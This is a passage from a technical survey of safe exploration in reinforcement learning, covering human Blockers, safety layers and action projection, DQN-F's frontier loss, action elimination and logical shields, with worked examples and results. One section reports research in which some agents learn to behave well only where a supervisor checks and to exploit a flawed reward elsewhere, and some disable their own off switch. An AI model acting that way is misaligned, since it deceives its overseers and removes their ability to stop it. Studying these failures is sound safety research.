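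Labelling takes more work when the agent behaves better, because the Blocker still needs the same number of dangerous examples and the person must look through far more safe actions to find them. An algorithm that learns faster can have the same effect, because it stops attempting catastrophes sooner. Running without a Blocker is not safe either, since the agent may forget what it learned or fail to apply it in the new game.

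Labelling also takes a lot of human time when hazards are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, a person would need about 350 eight-hour days to watch every frame.

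The Blocker still saves a great deal of work compared with watching the whole of training. According to the 2018 conference version of *Trial without Error*, labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level of play. At that speed, a person would have had to watch for 500 hours. (The conference version gives 125 hours, which appears to be the number of four-hour sessions.)

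Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. But the algorithm that decides when to call must not miss any new kind of catastrophe, so it must meet the same standard as the Blocker.

### Later attempts to reduce the labour

One way to lower ρ is to make the agent meet hazards more often during labelling. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) sometimes started their simulated robots next to an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the robots would not learn to stay away. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and the labelling lasted about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 hours for a four-legged robot. With real machines, this approach would rely more on the overseer's reactions, because it deliberately creates more dangerous moments.

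Xu and colleagues also addressed catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. Before each move, their system uses a learned model of the environment to predict several steps ahead, and the Blocker checks the predicted steps. In one task, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 can slow down by at most 0.002 per step, so it needs up to 13 steps to stop. Looking ahead prevented almost all collisions, while the original method, which used the same Blocker without prediction, did not reliably prevent them.

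Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to train a better Blocker from fewer labels. A person oversaw at most 1,000 steps in two small grid worlds while a planner chose the moves using a learned model of the environment. The agent with both the planner and a Blocker had 7 catastrophes in one world and 22 in the other, compared with 54 and 157 for an ordinary agent with a Blocker. Much of this gain came from the planner, because without a Blocker the agent with the planner had 49 and 100 catastrophes, compared with 162 and 188 for the ordinary agent.

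Recall, the share of dangerous actions that the Blocker catches, averaged 98% with the planner and 98.5% without it over four training-set sizes, although Prakash and colleagues write that training with the planner gave higher recall. The planner did reduce false alarms, from 30% of all alarms to 19% after 1,000 labelled steps. At that point both Blockers caught at least 96% of the dangerous actions in test data, but adding a Blocker to the ordinary agent in the second world cut its catastrophes only from 188 to 157. Good results on test data were evidently a poor guide to how well a Blocker protects an agent during training.

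People can also label imaginary behaviour, so that a system can learn to recognise unsafe states without visiting them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced a method that uses a model to generate this behaviour. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the approach with real people in an apple-collecting game, one version of which had a cliff edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring safely to provide data for the model and another 10 hours rating imaginary clips.

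In the cliff version, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All the remaining training falls were the contractors' mistakes. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, whereas the standard agent ate all three. The labour took 170 hours, far more than for the Atari games, but the amount did not depend on how often a real agent attempted a catastrophe. Rahtz and colleagues could generate clips that their system predicted would be especially bad and have people rate those. They note that the method may be less suited to sudden dangers with no recognisable lead-up, such as a robot dropping a porcelain cup.

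Another option is to ask for fewer judgements. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) requested feedback only on episodes that contained enough unfamiliar states. This method used about 1,950 queries on average and performed better than the other ways of choosing episodes they tested, which used 2,000. In many tasks, one judgement covered a whole episode, which saves effort but causes false alarms because the safe steps in a bad episode also count as unsafe. The feedback arrives after the episode, so it cannot block dangerous actions. It also came from a script, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real people would give noisier answers.

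Work on real robot arms has reduced how much of the time a person must be in control. In HIL-SERL, a common method for training such arms, an operator takes over and corrects the robot when necessary. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this demands constant vigilance, and that the resulting fatigue, delays and cost limit how long training can run. Their alternative, AutoSERL, uses one demonstration to recover from failures automatically. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a network to detect when the robot has stopped making progress and steer it back, which reduced the share of human-controlled steps from 34.3% to 14.6%. Four months later, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, reported a human intervention rate of 0.77% over five tasks, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL and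 14.29% for AutoSERL.

Despite these figures, the robots may still need substantial supervision. Deng and colleagues mainly wanted to replace interventions in which the robot was stuck, not in danger, and Lin and colleagues kept a person ready to stop the arm. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) similarly found that training a simulated drone with both demonstrations and takeovers required 32% less human data than demonstrations alone, but a person still had to watch throughout. Total work can even grow as takeovers become rarer if people spend more time on labelling and audits, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026).

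Replacing the person's judgement altogether has had mixed results. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a caption, to score driving scenes against descriptions of safe and dangerous situations. They class an episode as catastrophic if its cost exceeds four times the budget. In heavy simulated traffic, adding the scores to training cut the share of such episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in light traffic the share rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. In a separate racing task, they found no sign that the scores gave any warning in the 40 steps before each collision. A Blocker has to act before the collision, so scores like these could not replace the overseer.

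## Safety layers: correcting a continuous action before it is carried out (2018)

A safety layer is a calculation that runs after an agent's policy and changes an unsafe action to the nearest one predicted to be safe. Dalal and colleagues designed theirs for continuous actions, such as the thrust of an engine. A person overseeing an Atari game could replace a blocked move with one of a few others, but a continuous action has infinitely many alternatives. The safety layer finds a safe one using measurements that each have a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall. A violation is any step on which a measurement crosses its limit. Dalal and colleagues wanted no violations during training, which is much stricter than a cost budget.

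### Predicting the effect of an action

Let c(s) be the measurement in state s, scaled so that higher values are more dangerous, and let C be its limit. (For a wall, c can be the distance multiplied by −1.) The layer has to predict the measurement in the next state, s′, before the environment carries out action a. It uses the approximation

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where g(s) contains one number for each component of the action, showing how much c rises when that component rises by 1. A neural network calculates g(s) from the state. Dalal and colleagues trained it to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual measurements, and found that ten hidden units were enough.

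The machine's operators supply the measurement and its limit, so the network only has to learn how actions affect the measurement. It can be trained on logs of past operation, even if no one knows how the logged actions were chosen. For their experiments, Dalal and colleagues generated the data with 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending at a time limit or a violation. Random actions can break the limits during this stage, which the violation counts below exclude. The researchers say a real plant would deal with this by setting a cautious limit and switching to a backup controller whenever the agent crossed it.

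Accurate predictions did not guarantee a good safety layer. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action for a whole episode, the network's predictions improved, but the layer performed worse than when they chose a new random action at every step. The same was true of Prakash and colleagues' Blockers.

The formula also has no term for what happens when the agent does nothing. A spaceship drifting towards a wall with its engines off gets closer at every step, but with a = 0 the model predicts no change. Dalal and colleagues allowed for momentum by setting C below the real limit, so the layer would start correcting early. This works when a few steps are enough to stop, but it would not help with Hans and colleagues' gas turbine, where a fatal outcome can already be unavoidable seven steps before it happens.

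### Deriving the correction

Let μ be the action that the policy proposes. The layer looks for the action a that

minimises ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

If μ already meets the condition, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies on the boundary, where c + g·a = C. The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and g points in exactly that direction, so the answer has the form a* = μ − λg for some positive number λ. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives c + g·μ − λ(g·g) = C, and therefore

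λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)).

The maximum with 0 covers the case where μ is already safe. The layer recalculates this multiplier λ at every step, whereas intrinsic fear uses a fixed penalty weight.

Suppose c = 0.8, C = 1, g = (0.5, 0) and the policy outputs (1, 0.2). The predicted measurement is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit. Since g·g = 0.25, λ is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, and the corrected action is (1 − 1.2 × 0.5, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2). The new prediction is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, exactly at the limit. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the measurement.

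With several measurements, the closed form requires that at most one constraint is active, meaning that the nearest safe action lies on at most one boundary. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest. They calculate λ for each constraint and apply the correction for the constraint with the largest λ. This rule can pick the wrong constraint when the proposed action breaks two. If the example had a second measurement with c = 0.95, C = 1 and g = (0.1, 0), its λ would be 0.05/0.01 = 5. The rule would choose it and return (0.5, 0.2), which puts the first measurement at 1.05. The nearest safe action is still (0.4, 0.2), which satisfies both limits and lies on only one boundary. Choosing the constraint with the largest λ‖g‖, the distance its correction moves the action, would give this answer. The error matters little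 when all the measurements respond about equally to the action, as distances to walls often do.

The derivation also assumes that some safe action exists, and it places no bounds on the action. If c in the first example had already reached 1.6, the formula would return −1.2 for the first component, which an engine with a range of −1 to 1 could not deliver.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a general network that took both the state and the action as input. It also produced safe corrections, but each one required a slow search that might not find the nearest safe action. The linear version needs about three lines of code.

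### Four simulated tasks

In the two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball, in one dimension or three, to follow a target that jumps to a new place every 2 seconds. In the two Spaceship tasks, it controls the thrust of a ship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and its only reward is 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target. An episode ends with a violation if the ball leaves its box or the ship's bow touches a wall. The safety layer used tighter limits, set 0.1 inside the ball's box (sides of length 1) and 0.05 from the ship's walls (1 apart in the corridor).

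Dalal and colleagues trained all agents with DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They compared plain DDPG, DDPG with the safety layer, and DDPG with a penalty for getting close to a boundary. For the penalty, they tried six widths of the forbidden margin and used the best one for each task.

The agent with the safety layer had no violations in any of the four tasks across ten random seeds. The other agents ended a significant share of their episodes with a violation at every penalty margin width, and the best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern. These counts come from evaluation episodes that alternated with training episodes, though the paper describes training as free of violations too.

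The layer also improved sample efficiency. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target, and the penalty made plain DDPG worse. The layer let the ship explore until it found the target, whereas most episodes without it ended early because the ship hit a wall. Part of this advantage comes from the 1,000 episodes of earlier data, which the other agents did not have. Krasowski and colleagues classify the method as probabilistic because a layer with a learned model can miss an unsafe action.

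### What an agent learns when its actions are altered

In videos of the spaceship, the layer intervenes less often as training goes on, which suggests that the agent gradually learned to steer away from the walls itself. Not every algorithm would learn to do this. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what happens when something, such as a safety layer, a human overseer or a damaged motor, changes the policy's chosen action before it reaches the environment.

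They describe the alteration by a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without any alteration, this is simply π(a | s). The algorithms they studied differ in how they value the next state s′:

- Q-learning uses the highest Q-value of any action in s′, whether or not the overseer would allow that action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the Q-value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any alteration.
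- Empirical Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action that the environment actually receives next.
- Evolution strategies do not use Q-values. They try out variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn more reward.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody altered its actions, because the algorithms' learning targets do not depend on how actions are altered. Empirical Sarsa, if it converges, accounts for alterations in future states but not in the current one, so it can learn to avoid states where an overseer interferes. Evolution strategies can also learn to make choices that do not trigger the overseer.

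A small experiment shows the difference. An agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Either way, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

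| Algorithm | Chosen place | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task properly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies averaged more by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they reveal the flaw in the reward function.

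Ignoring alterations also has disadvantages. In one grid world, an agent can disable its own off switch, and in another it can drink whisky that makes its later moves erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores a safety layer has no incentive to get around it or to stop proposing dangerous actions, so the layer has to stay on.

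The proof for Q-learning applies only when Q-values are stored in a table, and it requires the environment to carry out every action in every state repeatedly. A layer that stops every dangerous action breaks this condition. The agent never sees what a dangerous action leads to, so its estimate for that action can remain arbitrarily wrong.

The result depends on which action the designer records. Langlois and Everitt's versions of Q-learning and Sarsa record the action the environment receives. If the designer records the agent's proposed action instead, the agent learns as though the alteration were part of the environment, so even Q-learning takes it into account.

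### Correcting in the policy or in the environment

The same choice arises with continuous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training an agent whose unsafe actions are moved to the nearest safe one, a method called action projection. The first treats the correction as part of the environment, so the agent learns the value of its proposed actions. The second treats the correction as the last step of the policy, so the agent learns the value of the corrected actions, and training has to account for how each correction depends on the proposal. The paper places Dalal and colleagues' layer in the second group.

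In theory, both approaches have the same best achievable return. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two approaches also produce identical training updates for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states. The choice matters for algorithms such as DDPG and its successor TD3, which output a single action and improve it by following the slope of the estimated Q-value.

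With these algorithms, many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action, a problem the paper calls action aliasing. In the worked example, the layer turns (0.7, 0.2), (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.2) all into (0.4, 0.2). If the best action is (0.1, 0.2), an agent that proposes (1, 0.2) gets no sign that it should reduce the first component, because a small reduction leaves the corrected action the same.

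When the correction is part of the policy, this loss of information is exact. Differentiating the formula for a* with respect to μ gives

∂a*/∂μ = I − ggᵀ/(g·g),

where I is the identity matrix. With g = (0.5, 0), the result is a matrix that keeps the second component of any training signal and multiplies the first by 0. When the correction is part of the environment, a perfect Q-value estimate would be equally flat in that direction. Real estimates are imperfect and usually have some slope left, which can be enough to move the agent back towards the safe region. The Ball tasks may have hidden this weakness in Dalal and colleagues' layer, because the target always stayed at least 0.1 inside the region that the layer enforced.

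A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. Moving (1, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2) would incur a penalty of 0.36w, where w is a weight the designer chooses. This works directly when the correction is part of the environment. When it is part of the policy, the trainer can add the squared distance to the policy's loss, but this only moves proposed actions as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second value network, a "penalty critic", that estimates all future penalties and can move the agent further inside the set.

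They tested these versions with TD3 on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. The table gives the average return over seven training runs. Returns closer to zero are better. The versions with a remedy use the best of four values of w.

| Task | Environment | Environment with penalty | Policy | Policy with distance loss | Policy with penalty critic |
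| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, correcting in the environment was better than correcting in the policy in every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. With a remedy, correcting in the policy was at least as good as correcting in the environment with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The standard deviations (5 to 23) are also large compared with many of the differences.

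A penalty also changes how much the agent depends on the correction. In the energy task, the environment version without a penalty still needed about 17 corrections per episode after training. With w = 1 it needed none, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The lower return may be acceptable if the correction might later fail or be switched off.

### Projection, replacement and masking

Projection is one of three ways to enforce safe actions that Krasowski and colleagues compared in their benchmark. Action replacement swaps the proposed action for a safe one that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Logical shields and human overseers also replace actions in this way. Action masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses.

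For continuous actions, they proposed a simple form of masking that scales the full range of actions down to the safe range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, a choice of 1 becomes 0.4 and a choice of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Different choices stay different, so this avoids aliasing. But the safe range must have the same centre as the full range. In the worked example, the first component is safe from −1 to 0.4, so masking would have to discard the safe values below −0.4, including the strongest moves away from the hazard.

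Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones, which performed best on average in the benchmark, also intervened much less often than projection. One likely reason is that projection moves every unsafe action to the boundary of the safe region, so the agent tries boundary actions far too often, while random replacement draws actions from the whole region.

Krasowski and colleagues also tested what the trainer should record after a correction. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Recording the corrected action helped with projection but lowered performance with replacement. Recording the proposed action without a penalty worked much worse for projection than for replacement, as one would expect from aliasing.

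All three methods need a reliable model of the system to guarantee safety, and Krasowski and colleagues' way of checking actions requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows. Dalal and colleagues' layer needs only measurements and logged data, but it does not guarantee safety.

### Newer safety layers for robots

Some safety layers interfere even with safe actions. ATACOM, a method for robot arms and drones, uses a model of the robot to restrict its movement near a limit. Unlike Dalal and colleagues' formula, it also compensates for the robot's drift when no action is taken. But it shrinks all movement perpendicular to the boundary, including movement away from it, so a robot near a limit has trouble leaving. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed this by calculating whether the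 proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit and switching off that constraint if it would not. Dalal and colleagues' layer already leaves such actions unchanged if it predicts they are safe.

Magliano and colleagues tested the change on simulated air hockey and on a drone that follows a moving target around an obstacle, using 15 random seeds. Agents learned faster in all the tasks. Violations stayed close to zero and were generally no more common than with the original ATACOM, except in the first epochs of training, when the looser constraints allowed more movement. This exception matters because safe exploration has to cover the start of training too. Magliano and colleagues say that the original method's guarantee still holds if the model is perfect. Their air hockey model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller, so they suggest that faster movements may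 have caused small violations.

ATACOM can also learn its constraints from data. In one air hockey task, the safest version learned the constraint directly, without estimating future violations, and skipped the usual warm-up period in which the robot moves without constraints. Most of the improvement came from shortening this unprotected phase. Dalal and colleagues' random episodes are a similar phase, which their violation counts exclude.

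*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor safety layer that removes the assumption of a single active constraint. The layer combines four limits on the drone's tilt, all set at 60°, with a condition that makes the drone lose rotational energy. It looks for the smallest change to the proposed torque that satisfies all five constraints. Torque has three components, so at most three independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 possible sets of active constraints. The exact version checks them all and keeps the smallest valid correction, and a faster version approximates the answer.

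Cesareo and colleagues trained the agents with PPO for about a billion steps. On the training path, the average sideways error was 0.157 m with plain PPO, 0.069 m with the exact layer and 0.062 m with the approximate one. The improvement remained when they switched the layers off after training, with errors of 0.067 m and 0.062 m respectively. On a circular path not used in training, the errors with the layers off were 0.041 m and 0.043 m, compared with 0.165 m for plain PPO.

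Cesareo and colleagues conclude that the policies had internalised safe behaviour, but their test with the layer off measured only tracking error and reward, not tilt violations. With the exact layer on, the drone never broke the roll limit on the training path. When it started far from the path, its roll reached 99.9° and stayed over the limit for up to nine steps in a row, compared with six for plain PPO. The solver found a valid correction every time, so either its predictions were wrong or the motors could not deliver the torque the correction required.

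Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor experiment also suggests caution about switching a safety layer off, because training with one does not by itself teach an agent to manage without it. Their TD3 agent, trained with corrections in the environment and no penalty, still triggered about 194 corrections per episode after training. A penalty weight of 2 reduced this to about 46.

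## Learning from rejected actions: a Q-network told what is forbidden (2019)

A safety layer adjusts a hazardous action, but many machines reject it instead. A robot's temperature monitor, for example, can block a command that would overheat a motor. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, adapted the deep Q-network to learn from such rejections. Their algorithm, DQN-F, receives a flag f after each proposed action, with f = 1 if the system rejected the action and f = 0 otherwise. A violation here is a rejected proposal, which does no harm as long as the safeguard works. Seurin and colleagues wanted the agent to make fewer of these proposals and to learn its task sooner.

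### Why Q-learning learns little from a rejection

After a rejection, the agent is still in the same state and has earned nothing, so r = 0 and s′ = s. The Q-learning target for the rejected action is therefore

0 + γ maxₐ′ Q(s, a′).

If γ is 0.99 and the best action in the state is worth 1, the rejected action is worth 0.99. With γ = 0.999, which some deep reinforcement learning systems use, the difference between the two actions shrinks to 0.001. A neural network's estimation errors can easily exceed that.

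Mistakes also take a long time to correct. Suppose the network values a rejected action at 1 and the best valid action at 0.9. The agent proposes the rejected action, nothing happens, and the new target is 0.99. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, it takes 106 rejections for the estimate to fall below 0.9. In a task that rewards only success, an agent that has never succeeded has even less information to distinguish valid actions from rejected ones, because the targets for both are close to zero.

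According to *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018), an agent that learns only from rewards must, in the worst case, try an action about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) times to establish that the action is worse than the best one by ε. An action that changes nothing is worse by only (1 − γ) times the value of the state, so the number of tries grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁵. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 10 billion.

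### The frontier loss

Seurin and colleagues borrowed their solution from methods that learn from expert demonstrations. Those methods add a loss that raises the Q-value of the expert's action above all the others by a margin m. DQN-F does the reverse with a rejected action a⁻, which should rank below every valid action:

Q(s, a⁻) ≤ min Q(s, a) − m, taking the minimum over the valid actions a.

The frontier loss measures how far the network's estimates are from meeting this condition:

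J_F = Q(s, a⁻) − min [Q(s, a) − m].

The trainer adds it to the ordinary Q-learning loss with a weight of 0.5. Seurin and colleagues set m to 0.1 because rewards in their tasks lay between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent is facing an exit that gives a reward of 1, so moving forward is worth 1. Turning left or right is worth 0.99² = 0.98, because the agent has to turn back before it can leave. A rejected action is worth 0.99. The frontier is at 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88, so J_F is 0.11. The ordinary loss pulls the rejected action's estimate towards 0.99, while the frontier loss pulls it towards 0.88. If both losses are squared and the valid estimates stay fixed, the estimate settles at (0.99 + 0.5 × 0.88)/1.5 = 0.953. This widens the gap between the rejected action's estimate and the best action's value from 0.01 to 0.047.

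### Guessing which actions are valid

The frontier loss requires a list of valid actions, but the agent has usually tried only one action in each state. DQN-F therefore trains a second network, with the same architecture as the Q-network, to predict whether each action is valid. Only the action the agent tried has a label, so training updates only that action's output. An action counts as valid only if its prediction passes a threshold, which reduces mistakes early in training.

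The whole procedure works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action by ε-greedy exploration.
2. The system carries out the action or rejects it, and the trainer stores the state, action, reward, next state and flag in the replay buffer.
3. The trainer draws a batch from the buffer and computes the ordinary Q-learning loss.
4. For each rejected action in the batch, the classifier predicts which actions are valid in that state, and the trainer finds the lowest Q-value among them.
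5. If the rejected action is not at least m below that value, the trainer adds the square of the shortfall to the frontier loss.
6. The trainer updates the Q-network on the combined loss and the classifier on the stored flags.

(The published pseudocode applies step 5 only if the rejected action is more than m above the worst valid one. This contradicts the formula and would leave the example above uncorrected, so it is probably a sign error.)

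The loss pushes down only actions that were actually rejected, so the classifier's errors affect only the frontier. If the classifier misses the worst valid action, the frontier is too high and the loss too weak. If it labels a forbidden action as valid, the loss may push one forbidden action below another, which does little harm. Seurin and colleagues report that the classifier was poor early in training but that this did not hurt DQN-F's performance.

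### Results in MiniGrid and TextWorld

MiniGrid is a simple visual maze in which the agent has up to 200 steps to reach a green exit. Seurin and colleagues made five copies of the three basic moves (turn left, turn right and go forward), giving 15 actions. The background colour of each room determines which three actions work there. Plain DQN reached the exit only about 20% of the time. It usually learned the right actions for one room, then kept selecting forbidden ones in the others.

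TextWorld generates text adventures. The game in this experiment had three rooms, seven objects and 46 commands such as "take sword", most of which the simulator rejected at any given moment. Plain DQN solved the game about half the time and never found the reward in the other half.

In both tasks, DQN-F's learning curves show fewer forbidden actions and a higher success rate than plain DQN's. The curves are averages over five random seeds in MiniGrid and nine in TextWorld, and the paper gives no final figures for DQN-F. In a MiniGrid state shown after 150 episodes, or 30,000 steps, DQN-F's Q-values already clearly separated valid from forbidden actions, whereas plain DQN still had trouble separating them after 100,000 updates. Seurin and colleagues acknowledge cherry-picking these examples. If the step count is exact, every episode ran to its 200-step limit, so the agent had not yet reached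 the exit and had learned the separation from the rejections.

Plain DQN never received the flag, so the experiments do not show that the frontier loss is the best way to use it. A fairer comparison would have included an agent that received a fixed penalty for each rejection, or one that could not choose actions the classifier labelled forbidden. The forbidden actions were also useless rather than harmful, so the results provide little evidence about hazards that a safeguard might miss.

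### When a valid action is worse than standing still

The frontier loss assumes that every valid action is better than every rejected one. This is false in the exit example, where turning away is worth 0.98 and a rejected action is worth 0.99. The error is harmless there because the agent only needs to rank moving forward highest.

It matters more when a valid action is very bad. Suppose the safeguard fails to block a step into a hole, which ends the episode with no reward. The step counts as valid and is worth 0, so the frontier loss penalizes any rejected action whose estimate is above −0.1. Training can also reduce this penalty by raising the estimate for the hole, and the paper describes nothing that prevents this. With 12 rejected actions, squared losses and equal amounts of data on each action, the estimates would settle at about 0.92 for the rejected actions and 0.87 for the hole.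 The exit would still have the highest estimate, at 1, but the agent would greatly underestimate how bad the hole is. If the trainer held the valid estimates fixed when computing the frontier loss, the hole would stay at 0 and the rejected actions would settle at about 0.63.

A rejected action can even be the best choice if every valid one leads to a negative return. If the best valid action has a value of −5 and rejection carries no penalty, standing still for one step has a value of 0.99 × −5 = −4.95, where 0.99 is the discount factor. An agent that maximises reward would then keep proposing forbidden actions in order to stand still. The frontier loss would discourage this, but so would penalising each step the agent stands still.

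### Removing forbidden actions

Zahavy and colleagues removed forbidden actions from the agent's choices instead of lowering their values. Their agent plays Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s, and the game's replies to nonsensical commands serve as the flag. A second network learns to predict the flag, and a linear model on top of it estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent drops an action when

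predicted flag − uncertainty > ℓ,

where ℓ was 0.6 in the experiments. An action with a predicted flag of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2 is out, but one with an uncertainty of 0.4 stays in until the agent has more evidence. Dropped actions also no longer count towards the maximum in the Q-learning target.

If the linear model fits, the agent tries an invalid action in a given state at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times, where β controls the width of the uncertainty and u is the lowest average flag for an invalid action. With β = 0.5, as in the experiments, and a flag that is always right (u = 1), the limit is 13 tries, although the theorem requires a β that depends on the noise and the amount of data. The difference between 13 and 10 billion shows how much information the flag contains.

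In a Zork quest with 215 actions, this agent learned much faster than plain DQN and did about as well as an agent given only 35 relevant actions. In the full game, it scored 44 out of 350 with 131 actions and 16 with 1,227. Zahavy and colleagues also tested noisy flags in a small grid world, where eliminating actions helped unless the flag was almost random.

The method does not need to know in advance which actions are forbidden, but the flag must mark only actions that no optimal policy would take. Nonsensical commands meet this condition, but a dangerous action may be optimal, as when the Road Runner agent earned more points by dying. The flag arrives only after the action, so a real machine would need a separate safeguard during its first tries. Seurin and colleagues object that wrongly removing a valid action can do irreversible damage, whereas a lowered Q-value can recover.

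However, lowering an action's value where it is invalid can also make an agent less likely to choose it where it is valid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied agents that learn by trial and error which actions are invalid. In the game Craftax, "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent that has not yet found a staircase learns not to descend, and because it uses the same network for all states, it also becomes less likely to descend when it reaches one. The probability of choosing "descend" on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. Masking the invalid actions prevented this.

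The frontier loss also lowers the Q-values of rejected actions through a shared network, so it could have the same side effect. Zabounidis and colleagues tested a different family of algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, and nobody appears to have checked DQN-F for the problem. MiniGrid's coloured rooms make it easy for a network to tell where each action is valid, which may have kept any such effect small.

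Agents trained with masks come to depend on them. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, the agents' return in Craftax fell from as much as 45.6 to −0.9, because they had never had to learn which actions were valid. Training a validity classifier alongside the masked agent, and using its predictions in place of the true masks, raised the return to 43.2, compared with 43.9 for an agent trained without masks. The classifier still needed correct labels during training.

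### Shields that start with the rules

A logical shield blocks forbidden actions from the first step but requires more information from its designers. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues needs a safety rule written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen) and a coarse model that covers everything the environment might do. An algorithm then treats safety as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule.

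One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds, during which the outflow may be zero. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The agent does not have to overflow the tank to learn this. Its task is to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which neither it nor the shield needs to know beforehand.

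A shield that replaces unsafe actions has to stay on after training, even if the trainer penalises those actions, because the final policy may still choose them. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picked the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

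In another experiment, a deep Q-network was trained to steer a simulated car around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute. The car never crashed with the shield on, but was still crashing at the end of training without it. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the score. It read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, which a real machine could not do.

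Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, removed this dependence on the simulator by locating hazards in camera images. They trained an object detector on artificial pictures made from one image of each relevant object pasted onto a background. A theorem prover checked the safety rules beforehand. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle at position o, the rule allows acceleration a only if

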